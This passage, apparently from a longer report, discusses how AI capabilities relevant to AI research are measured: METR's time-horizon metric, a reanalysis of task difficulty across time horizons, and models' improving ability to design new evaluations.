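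Newer models may do better, but it is becoming harder to tell. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the evaluator METR's latest results on public models in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warned in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR is best known for its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it half the time.

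Even time horizons need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

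METR also tested work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than METR's standard for a useful evaluation. In the judgment of METR's staff, then, models are improving at designing evaluations, the job that Wen and colleagues expect to become the bottleneck.
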